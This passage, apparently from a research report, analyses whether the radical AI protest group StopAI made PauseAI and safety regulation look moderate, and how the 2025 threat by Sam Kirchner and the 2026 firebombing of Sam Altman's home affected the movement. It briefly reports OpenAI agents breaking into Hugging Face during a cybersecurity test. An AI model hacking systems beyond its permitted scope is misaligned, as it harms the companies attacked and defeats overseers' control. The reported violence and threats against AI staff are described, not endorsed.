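| Moderates' demand | Mostly modest, such as humane farming | PauseAI wants a halt; others want testing | Better fit for mainstream regulation |
| Shared past | Mentioned only in the fracking study, where the gain was unclear | StopAI's founders met through PauseAI | Possibly a smaller gain |
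| Public distancing | None in the flank experiments | PauseAI repeatedly disowns StopAI | Larger gain, if people hear about it |
| Familiarity of the cause | High for climate, lower for animal rights | Low in 2024, much higher by late 2026 | Early blockades riskier than later ones |
| Audience | Members of the public | Also lawmakers, donors, journalists and AI companies | No direct prediction for these audiences |

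## Has StopAI made PauseAI or safety regulation look moderate?

Some people who follow both groups closely see PauseAI as the reasonable one, but no lawmaker, official or AI company appears to have publicly cited StopAI as a reason to deal with PauseAI or support a law. PauseAI has grown a lot since StopAI's first blockade in October 2024, but its biggest surge came after alarming news about AI, and its largest crowds have gathered in London, far from StopAI's protests in San Francisco.

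### Do radicals widen the debate?

Holly Elmore argued in 2023, before StopAI existed, that radicals can help moderates. She wrote that in animal advocacy, radical vegans could make it easier for "the reasonable ones" to gain access to institutions. In AI, she expected calls for a pause to make milder proposals less controversial. By the same reasoning, StopAI should make PauseAI look moderate, although Elmore did not want to take part in its founders' plans.

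A PauseAI volunteer who had given up a career in machine learning agreed that a radical flank "primes an audience for moderate persuasion". The volunteer meant this mainly as reassurance that campaigners who turned out to be too extreme might still have done some good.

StopAI co-founder Guido Reichstadter wanted to win outright, rather than help a moderate group win something smaller. During an abortion-rights protest in 2022, he said in a video that civil resistance would bring radical change "in the shortest time necessary", UnHerd reported.

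It is hard to credit StopAI with widening the debate, because others had already done so. YouGov polled American adults in the week after the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, and between 58% and 61% supported a pause on AI research, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities, a research group, repeated the poll and got 51%. That August, 58% supported a six-month pause. Polls therefore showed majority support for a pause at least a few months before StopAI existed.

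The argument is stronger for politicians, who had been much slower to say such things. Less than two years after StopAI began blocking doors to demand a permanent ban, Bernie Sanders proposed one in the Senate. This is probably the best circumstantial evidence that StopAI shifted the debate. But in between, Geoffrey Hinton and many other public figures had called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and a senator seeking political cover would more naturally cite a Nobel laureate than people who had chained an office door. StopAI's demand also rarely reached a large audience. Even in the clip from jail that Democracy Now! broadcast, Wynd Kaufmyn didn't mention a permanent ban.

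Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, defends unpopular protests differently. He argues that onlookers who say they support the cause but can't stand the methods have approved of the only thing that matters, the cause. When a PauseAI supporter summarised this argument online, a reader replied that the approval might have existed before the protest and might have been higher without it. The 2023 polls make that a strong reply in the case of AI.

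### Would officials prefer a peaceful partner?

Another argument is that a radical fringe gives moderates bargaining power. One of its defenders wrote that every successful nonviolent push for a major change in government had been accompanied by "a disavowed activist fringe", and gave Gandhi and Martin Luther King as examples. Officials can ignore the moderates in a movement without a fringe at little risk, because the moderates will stay polite. When there is a fringe, ignoring the moderates may drive their frustrated supporters into it, which makes compromise the less risky choice.

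Elmore gave a similar example from animal advocacy. The Humane League asks food companies for welfare pledges and sometimes protests against them. A company that refuses might instead have to deal with Direct Action Everywhere, whose activists enter farms at night, take animals away and film the conditions. She argued that companies are more willing to make a pledge when the alternative is worse.

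The historical examples are weaker than they look. A reader pointed out that King organised sit-ins and marches that blocked streets. The defender replied that he meant a violent or destructive fringe, which would exclude StopAI because it is committed to nonviolence. He also looked only at movements that succeeded, which can't show that a radical fringe helped, because many failed movements had one too.

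StopAI is also too small to be much of a threat. OpenAI dealt with the February 2025 blockade by calling the police, and about 20 people attended each press conference around Kaufmyn's trial. The bargaining argument works only if moderates might realistically join the radicals, but Elmore once said that people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer. In December 2026, while a 22-year-old was fasting outside Anthropic's headquarters, *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) still described a gap between AI safety advocates' sense of urgency and their openness to drastic measures.

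A peaceful group must also have something to offer the politicians it negotiates with. A commenter on da Rui and Fournes's funding appeal noted that American politicians knew which civil rights leaders to call, and could learn from them which concessions would end the disruptive protests. PauseAI can't promise that concessions would end StopAI's protests, because it doesn't control StopAI and StopAI wouldn't accept a temporary pause.

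An AI company also couldn't easily choose PauseAI US as a politer critic to deal with, because PauseAI US refuses to work with AI companies. The Humane League, by contrast, can benefit from a company's fear of Direct Action Everywhere because it has a pledge ready for the company to sign. If StopAI ever frightened OpenAI into talking to a critic, OpenAI would more likely choose an advocate of safety testing who already had contacts there.

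### Does StopAI get everyone more attention?

Radicals may also help by drawing attention, as Insulate Britain did for home insulation. Cathy Rogers told Transformer that a radical flank can make a topic more prominent so that "all boats rise". AI campaigners could use that attention. According to *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026), large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but the issue isn't yet extremely important to them.

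StopAI's early blockades left little impression even on people who study protest. Eight months after the first one, Social Change Lab's director wrote in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* that there was "no movement" holding AI to account. The article cited the Hollywood strikes, walkouts at Google and a campaign against facial recognition as examples of resistance, but didn't mention StopAI or PauseAI.

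### How journalists and insiders compare the groups

Journalists who describe both groups in detail present PauseAI as more restrained. In November 2025 Transformer called StopAI "the most radical of the groups" and described PauseAI's protests as small. Goldman wrote that Elmore had expelled StopAI's founders over lawbreaking, and quoted her on "democratic change through democratic means". A careful reader of either article would probably think better of PauseAI than of StopAI.

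However, both articles appeared just after a threat or an attack against people at OpenAI. Goldman's headline called both organisations "anti-AI groups facing questions", and Elmore complained to her of "being really smeared". PauseAI got its favourable comparison only because reporters were asking whether it was connected to a firebombing.

ControlAI can look more moderate than PauseAI. Transformer called it the "most professionalized" of the activist groups, since it lobbies politicians and doesn't organise demonstrations. If StopAI makes other groups look like sensible alternatives, ControlAI may gain more than PauseAI.

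People in the AI safety field disagree about whether PauseAI is moderate or radical. On a forum popular with researchers, one person called it "the reasonable [aspiring] mass-movement" and said StopAI was more radical, as we would expect if StopAI made PauseAI look moderate by contrast. Another compared PauseAI to the radical wings of other movements. An animal welfare researcher who had taken part in AI protests thought PauseAI was moderate in its tactics, "if not demands".

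In mid-2026, a PauseAI supporter worried that the group had a poor reputation. The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence had attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI, and he wondered whether people agreed with a pause but didn't want to be associated with the group. The institute has much more money and better contacts, which could explain the difference. Still, if StopAI had made PauseAI look respectable, a supporter would be less likely to have this worry almost two years after the first blockade.

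Mainstream organisations were at least still willing to appear beside PauseAI after the threat against OpenAI. PauseAI, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which came out in March, four months after the threat. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI endorsed it too, and PauseAI is more likely to be on the list because of shared allies than because it looked moderate next to StopAI.

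Elmore's own behaviour probably matters more than StopAI's to the policy advocates who deal with her. One of them wrote in 2026 that her personal attacks on social media made it hard for people in AI safety to work with PauseAI US. An employee of PauseAI US defended her for telling people that working at AI companies was wrong. Learning that StopAI blocks doors won't make the people she has attacked more willing to work with PauseAI US.

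### Lawmakers and companies

No public statement links StopAI to a meeting or a law, which is weak evidence that no link exists. A congressional aide who agreed to meet PauseAI because it seemed saner than StopAI would have no reason to say so publicly. But if aides often thought this way, some of them would probably have mentioned StopAI when they met PauseAI's volunteers.

In April 2026, days after the attack on Sam Altman's home, PauseAI US held a conference called PauseCon in Washington. Elmore was already answering reporters' questions about the attack. Volunteers came from as far away as Alaska. The organisers arranged meetings with congressional offices for at least sixty people and held a demonstration outside the Capitol.

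One participant published a detailed account of several meetings. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Aides asked how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether PauseAI engaged with the AI companies. He doesn't mention anyone bringing up StopAI or the attack. His account covers only a handful of offices, all Democratic, and he admitted that polite aides are hard to read. He found PauseAI's strategy more reasonable than online arguments about the group had led him to expect.

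PauseAI US's own lobbying could help ordinary safety regulation look moderate. The group told volunteers to ask first for a global treaty and a public statement about the risk of extinction. They could then bring up a more moderate option, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal. An aide who has just heard someone propose a worldwide halt may find a bill about testing mild by comparison, even if the aide has never heard of StopAI.

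In other countries, many politicians had barely heard from the public about AI. When a volunteer for PauseAI's Australian chapter first met a politician's aide, the aide claimed that no constituent had ever raised the subject, and an office like that has nothing to compare PauseAI with. Another founder of the chapter, a maths teacher with no political connections, got some meetings just by writing to politicians directly.

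PauseAI's best result with a company followed a request for less than a pause. In 2025 about 60 British politicians signed its letter calling on Google DeepMind to honour its safety commitments, and PauseAI also held a protest about those commitments. Google had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. According to da Rui and Fournes, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter. It is unclear whether the letter caused this, but the politicians were asking Google to keep a promise it had already made, and there is no sign that StopAI played a part.

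Safety regulation had also made progress before StopAI's first blockade. Transformer reported that AI safety advocates working inside the system helped get testing and transparency requirements into the EU's AI Act. President Biden had also issued an executive order on AI in October 2023. Donald Trump later rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. Both setbacks came after the blockade, but it would be unreasonable to blame StopAI for them.

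California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, three weeks before StopAI's first blockade, and signed another, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 demanded less of the companies than SB 1047 had, and its author drew on a report from experts whom Newsom had asked for advice after his veto. Those are much more obvious reasons for Newsom to change his answer than StopAI's protests. The timing is still consistent with StopAI having had some influence, since a legislator could have come to see regulation as the moderate option after months of protests in San Francisco.

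### PauseAI before and after the blockades

PauseAI was already active before StopAI existed. Its website lists at least eight protests in 2023, in places including Brussels, London, Melbourne and The Hague. Only a handful of people came to the first. The group has become much larger since then, but each stage of that growth has several possible explanations.

| Date | PauseAI's size | What StopAI had done | What else had happened |
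|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | A handful at its first protest | Did not exist | The open letter calling for a six-month pause |
| 2025 | More than 600 members, chapters in 13 countries | Blocked OpenAI's doors | A grant from the Future of Life Institute |
| February 2026 | About 300 at a joint march in London | Served Altman with a subpoena three months earlier | Other groups helped to organise the march |
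| September 2026 | Tens of thousands of sign-ups in Britain within days | Made news with Kaufmyn's jailing a month earlier | Reports of AI agents hacking companies, and new extinction warnings |
| November 2026 | Up to about 1,000 at a march in London | No comparable publicity since the jailing | The September surge |

The February march is a poor measure of PauseAI's own support. Da Rui and Fournes called it the largest AI safety protest to date, and wrote that people who had come because of AI's current harms ended up agreeing on a pause at the citizens' assembly afterwards. One attendee disputed that there was any such agreement, saying each table had just read out a list of its concerns. The same person complained that PauseAI's speaker at the march hadn't mentioned extinction. PauseAI may have looked moderate that day because it left out its most alarming claim.

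The crowd at PauseAI's own march in November is better evidence of growth. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put it at around 1,000, which matches the higher of the earlier estimates and is more than three times the February figure.

The surge came in September. If StopAI were driving this growth, it should have come in August, when Kaufmyn's jailing gave StopAI some of its widest coverage. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported that campaigners gathered outside Downing Street in September after a researcher at Anthropic put the risk of human extinction in the next ten years at more than 10%. PauseAI hasn't published monthly sign-up figures, so a smaller rise in August could have gone unnoticed.

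The location doesn't fit well either. Goldman described StopAI's work as based in San Francisco, but PauseAI's largest crowds have been in London. British newspapers did cover the jailing, so StopAI could have had some influence there, but people in the Bay Area had far more chances to compare the groups. Worry about AI also doesn't always lead to large protests, even when the news is alarming. Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026), a September profile of a German organiser, had a headline about why so few people were protesting.

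PauseAI also had little competition. According to *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, almost no major AI safety organisation had worked on activism or building coalitions. So people who wanted to protest lawfully about the risk of extinction from AI might well have joined PauseAI even if StopAI had never existed.

A flank effect like the one Haines found should be easiest to see in donations, but PauseAI Global has struggled to raise money. Even with a large donation it expected in mid-2026, its funds would last only until about December. In late November, Gates wrote that grassroots groups needed more funding within weeks. Donors may have given PauseAI more than they would have without StopAI, but there was no obvious surge in donations to moderate groups.

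### What else made people want regulation?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The research firm Engagious happened to be testing messages about AI safety that summer. Conservative and liberal men and women in its focus groups turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) shows how much difference the incident made.

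In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script's argument for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. The story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and horrified many participants. Warnings of future dangers that had seemed like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

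Engagious gave no figures for the size of the effect, and it changed other parts of the script too, including an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Focus groups also can't show what the whole country thinks. Still, the test result gives a direct reason to believe the break-in could change minds, and there is no similar evidence for a StopAI blockade.

Most of the participants had not heard about the break-in, in which an AI company's agents hacked another business, before they arrived. Even fewer had probably heard of StopAI, a small group that once chained that company's doors. This seriously weakens the idea that StopAI changed public opinion by making PauseAI or safety regulation look moderate.

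In the first round, participants supported six proposed policies, including government testing, incident reporting and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Conservatives distrusted regulation in general but were more open to specific measures. Mainstream safety regulation evidently looked moderate to these participants without a permanent ban to compare it with.

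Their existing worries help to explain why. Engagious advised campaigners to talk about jobs, data centres and harm to children before raising future dangers. People were also campaigning on such issues separately. In 2025 Data Center Watch reported a "sharp escalation" in local activism against data centres, according to Transformer. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) described how, by June 2026, artists and activists were organising over copyright, jobs and creative control.

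These complaints also bring people to PauseAI. The maths teacher who helped found its Australian chapter estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI. At PauseCon, an organiser described people signing a petition as soon as they heard it was against AI. They didn't seem to need reassurance that PauseAI was moderate. In October 2026, nurses, climate campaigners and women's groups joined a national walkout to "freeze" AI. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists neither PauseAI nor StopAI among the partners. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported that protesters at the Bay Area rally also wanted Congress to regulate AI more thoughtfully.

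The midterm elections gave politicians a further reason to act. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million. Less than three weeks before the vote, it reported no new donations for the previous quarter, while funds that support AI safety had become a major force (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Donors to the safety funds had a much stronger reason to give than a sit-in, because they faced a $100 million opponent. Their donations therefore only superficially resemble Haines's finding that money flowed to the respectable part of a movement.

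The elections probably did more to put regulation on politicians' agendas than to create demand for it, since voters already wanted it. The Hugging Face break-in and the September warnings best explain the new interest in PauseAI. Worries about jobs, children and data centres explain more of the support for ordinary regulation, because they existed before the break-in and don't depend on believing that AI could cause human extinction.

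The measured rise in support is also smaller than the phrase "growing support" suggests. Transformer reported that the share of people in Britain who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% in the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 survey to 72% in its next one. That is a large change, but Transformer published the figure in 2025, well before the Hugging Face break-in and Kaufmyn's trial. StopAI was then a tiny American group, and few of the people surveyed can have heard of it.

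### Why ordinary polls can't settle it

Pollsters who asked about PauseAI before and after a blockade would need enormous samples to detect a realistic contrast effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of adults know about StopAI, and that 5% of those adults start supporting PauseAI as a result. National support would then rise by 5% of 5%, or 0.25 percentage points.

Suppose also that about half the public already supports PauseAI, and that the pollsters want the usual 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people they need in each poll is

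n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 2.8² ÷ 0.0025² ≈ 627,000.

The two 0.5s are the shares of people who do and don't support PauseAI, 0.0025 is the change to be detected, and 2.8 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. Two ordinary polls of 1,000 people can reliably detect only a change of about six percentage points or more. Even if StopAI turned every adult who had heard of it into a PauseAI supporter, the change would probably be too small for those polls to detect.

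If support rose between two polls, even very large ones, the cause could be a blockade, a hacked company or a senator's speech, and the polls would not show which.

### A test that would work

An experiment avoids both problems, because the researchers decide who reads about StopAI. Social Change Lab's director has proposed a similar experiment on Manifund, a website where charitable projects seek donors. It would divide around 1,600 people among eight versions of a message about AI, then measure their opinions and actions such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. The proposal compares different harms, such as job losses and surveillance, but the same method could compare protest groups.

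A test of StopAI's effect would need fewer versions and more people in each. Four short news reports, using the groups' real names, would be enough:

1. A lawful PauseAI march, followed by an unrelated local story.
2. The same march, followed by StopAI's blockade of OpenAI.
3. The march and the blockade, with a sentence in which PauseAI disowns StopAI.
4. The blockade alone.

Everyone would then rate PauseAI and a law requiring safety tests. Those who hadn't read about PauseAI would get a one-line description of it. They could all also sign a petition for the law or join PauseAI's mailing list. Comparing responses to the first two reports would show whether PauseAI gains or loses support when people learn about StopAI. Responses to the third would show whether disowning StopAI helps, and responses to the fourth would show how people react when they don't hear about the march.

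If the effect is as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found (d = 0.14), the researchers would need about 800 people per report, or 3,200 in total. Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit its participants, so at the same rate, recruiting 3,200 people would cost no more than about $26,000. For a little extra, the researchers could contact everyone again a week later and ask which group had chained the doors. If many people answered "PauseAI", any benefit measured on the first day might not last in ordinary life.

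A survey experiment provides little evidence about lawmakers, but PauseAI could collect some itself. Da Rui and Fournes say PauseAI is setting up a system to record its contacts and their responses. After each meeting, volunteers could note whether the politician or aide brought up StopAI unprompted, and whether they did so to praise PauseAI's restraint or to question its connections. A few hundred entries would reveal more about political access than a national poll, though they would miss offices that never replied because they associated PauseAI with StopAI.

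## Have StopAI and the violence of 2025 and 2026 tainted the wider movement?

The violence damaged StopAI and embarrassed PauseAI, but it is much harder to show that it harmed advocates of ordinary safety regulation. StopAI also caused less of PauseAI's trouble than it first appears. In November 2025, one of StopAI's founders disappeared after allegedly threatening OpenAI's employees. Five months later, a man allegedly firebombed Sam Altman's home. Both groups say he was not a member, but he had spent two years on PauseAI's public chat server and apparently very little time on StopAI's forum.

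### Sam Kirchner's disappearance

Most of what is known about Kirchner's last week in StopAI comes from other members. They said he argued with them on Sunday 16 November 2025 over the wording of a message for a demonstration, then left the planning meeting saying he would go ahead alone. Matthew Hall, whom members had elected leader less than three weeks earlier, said Kirchner confronted him that evening and demanded access to the group's money. Hall refused, and said Kirchner then punched him several times in the head. Wynd Kaufmyn went to the hospital with Hall but had not seen the alleged assault. According to Hall, Kirchner was apologetic the next morning but also said, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me."

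StopAI said in a public statement that it kept Kirchner away from the money, told the police it was worried for the safety of AI developers, and expelled him. It also said he had accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge his actions publicly. Members were in contact with him until the evening of Thursday 20 November. Just before 4 a.m. the next day, he posted that he was no longer part of StopAI. He missed a court hearing that Friday over the February blockade, and members found his flat in West Oakland unlocked and empty. He had left his laptop and phone behind but taken his bicycle.

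StopAI then alerted the police again and warned the major AI companies. Shortly before 11 a.m., someone called 911 about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices. WIRED reported that someone on a police radio recording named the suspect and said he might have bought weapons. OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside, and to take off their badges and avoid clothes with the company's logo when they left. A senior member of OpenAI's security team told them there was no sign of "active threat activity".

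It is unclear what Kirchner threatened to do. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* quotes a San Francisco Standard report that callers told police he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". But StopAI, whose members made some of the emergency calls, wrote that it was "unaware of any specific threat". The callers may have told police more than StopAI put in its statement, or people may have exaggerated the threat as they repeated it.

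City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, reported that Kirchner wanted the money to buy a weapon. StopAI had said only that his behaviour made Hall fear he might get one. City Journal also called Kirchner "an actual would-be assassin", though it admitted that he might not have been the man near OpenAI's offices.

A judge issued a warrant for Kirchner in November because he missed the hearing, and in December the police warned that he could be armed and dangerous. He was still missing when Goldman wrote about the two groups in April 2026. That July, קאהאן (2026) still treated his disappearance as a mystery in *מוביל בתנועת ההתנגדות ל-AI נעלם והפעילים מתכוננים למלחמה*, an article on the Israeli site ynet. No court can try him over the alleged assault or threats while he is missing.

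### The attack on Altman's home

Federal prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from suburban Houston, travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman. On 10 April 2026, they say, he threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and tried to break the glass doors with a chair. He allegedly said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. No one was hurt.

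The police arrested him there with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document headed "Your Last Warning". According to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026), the document called for killing AI executives and their investors, listed names and addresses, and included an appeal for others to join him. He faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10.

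Moreno-Gama also faces state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson. At his first court appearance, his public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). The judge thought he was a danger to the public and kept him in custody. He pleaded not guilty in May, and the court ordered a mental health evaluation (Associated Press, 2026).

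*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that by June the police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to ask for a late checkout, because they thought she might have helped him. Whether she did matters for the argument about blame, since PauseAI called the attacker "a lone individual".

The defence said in July that Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now getting treatment. He had a diagnosis that could have allowed the court to order treatment instead of a trial, but Ward said the defence was not seeking that for now. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence was strong enough for a trial (Rodríguez, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). Neither the state nor the federal case had gone to trial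 by then, and he is presumed innocent in both.

Some coverage refers to "attacks" on Altman's home in the plural. Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people over a possible shooting from a car nearby. The Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO's home after last attack* (2026) reported that police gave no motive and did not mention Altman. Without a known motive, the second incident is not evidence about AI activism.

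### What the groups said

StopAI published the most damaging information in November, although it was the group with the most to lose. WIRED had withheld Kirchner's name, but StopAI named him the next day, described the alleged assault and said he might be dangerous. It would probably have said much less if it had cared only about its image. An adviser to the group later wrote that he felt responsible for not seeing that Kirchner might act out to this extent.

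PauseAI US condemned the threat and used most of its statement to explain that it had nothing to do with StopAI. It had reason to be thorough, since its February 2024 protest with Kirchner was easy to find online. PauseAI Global added a note to the old event page saying Kirchner had never been a member.

In April, PauseAI Global wrote that Moreno-Gama had joined its public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, but moderators had found one ambiguous and given him a warning. He had attended no events and had no role in the group. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as PauseAI normally does when it bans someone, but stopped once the group realised that investigators might need them. Disclosing the deletions was sensible, because anyone who noticed the missing messages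 could have accused PauseAI of a cover-up.

StopAI posted its own account on 14 April. It said that Moreno-Gama had asked several months before the attack whether talk of violence would get him banned from its forum, and that the answer was "a firm 'yes'". It also said that it had removed both of its founders in 2025 and that its current leaders were committed to nonviolence.

Elmore told Goldman that there was "no reason to think that this person had much to do with us", and pointed out that the Discord server was global and separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organise. Her group had already distanced itself from StopAI in November, and in April she also had to distance it from a server run under the PauseAI name.

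| Group | After the November 2025 threat | After the April 2026 attack |
|---|---|---|
| StopAI | Named and disowned Kirchner, and warned police and AI companies | Said Moreno-Gama left its forum after a warning, and that it had removed both founders |
| PauseAI Global | Noted that Kirchner had never been a member | Disclosed his 34 messages and one warning, and condemned people who blamed the movement |
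| PauseAI US | Condemned the threat and explained why it had refused to work with StopAI | Said the Discord server was separate from its own channels |

PauseAI Global did not mention StopAI in its April statement, though it could have pointed out that the suspect had also been on StopAI's forum. StopAI did not blame PauseAI either, at least in the parts of its post that Goldman quoted. Each group would have had trouble accusing the other of attracting him, since he had turned up in both places.

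### How the blame travelled

In November, blame spread beyond Kirchner. OpenAI's internal alert described him as being "from StopAI", although he had posted that morning that he had left. WIRED then mentioned PauseAI in the same sentence as StopAI. City Journal later compared him with the Zizians, a Bay Area group linked to several killings, but acknowledged that the killings had no direct connection to AI activism. Techdirt's headline presented Kirchner's disappearance as a "wake up call" about doomer rhetoric (talk of AI killing everyone).

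By July 2026, press coverage was also grouping Kirchner with people who had never blocked a door. According to Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'*, the Wall Street Journal described him as part of a larger movement of young people leaving their careers for "think tanks, nonprofits and street protest groups". An article about hard-line activists thus included think tank staff, whose work may be drafting testing requirements. The ynet article from the same month said that groups resisting AI worried American security agencies. It linked the groups to scientists' warnings of an apocalypse, and Kirchner's disappearance to fears of a violent campaign against technology companies. This is probably the clearest example of taint by association in the press, and it started with StopAI.

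The blame in April arose instead from Moreno-Gama's 34 messages on PauseAI's server, which averaged about one every three weeks. He called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*. On 3 December 2025, less than two weeks after OpenAI's lockdown, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." That could have been a call to join a march, and dozens of law-abiding campaigners have probably written something similar. PauseAI did not disclose which message led to his warning.

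Online commentators called him a "PauseAI activist", and The Verge also reported that he was a member of the server and that PauseAI denied he had any role. The federal prosecutors' press release mentioned neither PauseAI nor StopAI. Reporters and commentators connected the attack to the groups through his posts.

Kirchner and others who started StopAI had first met on the same PauseAI server. Both men had therefore spent time on a server that PauseAI deliberately leaves open to anyone, and PauseAI US vets its volunteers only at a much later stage. An open server helps a small group with little money find people who are worried about AI. Some of them will be in serious distress, and moderators who see only their messages may not be able to tell which.

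Even if StopAI had never existed, Moreno-Gama could have joined PauseAI's server and commentators could have called him a PauseAI activist. This seriously weakens the argument that StopAI is to blame for the damage to PauseAI's reputation in April. StopAI made matters worse mainly by supplying an earlier case, because an attack by a disturbed man is harder to dismiss when it follows a threat from a campaign group's founder. Goldman's article covered the attack and the lockdown together, and Nirit Weiss-Blatt cited the lockdown when she told Goldman that the "warning signs were there all along".

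The experiments with violent flanks don't help much here, because the violent activists in them belonged to a separate group from the peaceful ones, whereas PauseAI's critics were saying that the violent man came from PauseAI itself.

### Does talk of extinction lead to violence?

Weiss-Blatt objects to the message itself, arguing that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young and anxious people. She pointed Goldman to a 2024 documentary in which Elmore holds a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI" and urges activists to understand how little time is left. She also blamed Eliezer Yudkowsky and other prominent people who keep repeating the warning.

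StopAI gave critics like her a lot to cite. City Journal described a protest at which someone dressed as an OpenAI robot pretended to shoot a handcuffed man in the head. Kirchner had said that OpenAI's executives should be "charged with attempted murder of eight billion people". On a podcast, he said that StopAI's members didn't care about their criminal records because "we're all going to be dead soon". Someone who sincerely believes that has little reason to fear prison. StopAI relied on this when it asked people to get arrested, but the same belief would also remove one of the usual deterrents to violence.

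City Journal argued that political assassination requires a disaffected young man, a moral justification for violence, and friends who look the other way. It said StopAI had provided the justification, but credited the group for going to the police when the danger became real.

Moreno-Gama's writings partly support Weiss-Blatt. He warned of "impending extinction", according to court filings that the Associated Press described, so he clearly shared the fear that PauseAI and StopAI spread. It is much less clear that he got it from either group rather than from Yudkowsky's book, a newspaper or Altman's own "lights out" remark. His lawyers say he was psychotic. If so, the fear may have shaped what he did without being the main reason he became violent. A huge number of people have heard warnings about extinction, and two cases cannot show how much those warnings raise the risk of violence.

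In *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, PauseAI rejected the label "doomers" because it believes a pause is achievable. This answers a complaint about hopelessness, but Weiss-Blatt objects to telling people that extinction is close. PauseAI still does that in the same essay, which cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades.

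If the message itself leads to violence, checking signs and disowning StopAI will not protect PauseAI much. The criticism would also apply to scientists such as Hinton and to every policy group that cites extinction as a reason for testing laws. It would apply less to advocates who argue for the same laws because of fraud or harm to children.

Anton Leicht worries that a popular movement exposes serious AI safety organisations to association with protesters. The April attack fits this worry better than the events of November do, because a movement that recruits from the public cannot know everyone who reads its server. His argument therefore counts against PauseAI's whole approach, and PauseAI could not satisfy him just by keeping away from StopAI.

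Supporters of the two groups reply that frightened people will look for something to do whether or not anyone organises them. Valerie Sizemore, a StopAI co-leader, told Goldman that the attack made nonviolent organising "all the more important", because it would "give people something other than violence to do". PauseAI similarly said that without peaceful movements, desperate individuals would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Mauro Lubrano, the extremism researcher, pointed to the Luddites, English textile workers of the 19th century, who he said turned to violence after people ignored their concerns about machinery. He recommended engaging with anti-AI groups and thought it would be wrong to blame violence on their mere existence.

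Kirchner's case does not fit this reply well. He had a community and an outlet, which he used more than almost anyone. One supporter, Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, sometimes talked to him about toning things down and taking a breath. He apparently gave up on nonviolence anyway because he thought it was too slow. Hall also believed that StopAI's move towards a more hopeful message had left Kirchner feeling "betrayed and scared". Softening a group's rhetoric may be wise in the long run, but it can upset members who joined because of the old rhetoric.

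But the community did notice that something was wrong and called the police within days. No one seems to have done that for Moreno-Gama. He never attended a PauseAI event, and he stopped posting on StopAI's forum as soon as someone told him the rules. The warning kept talk of violence off the forum, as it should have, but it also ended his contact with people who might have learned what he was thinking. An organised group can only spot people who take part, and even then it seems better at noticing that a member is dangerous than at keeping a troubled person from becoming dangerous.

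### Signs of damage

StopAI suffered most. Goldman wrote that its momentum "unraveled" after Kirchner disappeared, and Sizemore said some members felt anxious about being associated with the attack on Altman's home. By June 2026, Gazetteer SF found that StopAI had a "meager online presence", its organisers were hard to reach, and most of its events were poorly attended. Kirchner's disappearance had made national news, so many people may have first heard of StopAI as the group whose co-founder had allegedly threatened to murder people. Still, StopAI was already tiny, and losing both founders in one year would have weakened it even without a police search.

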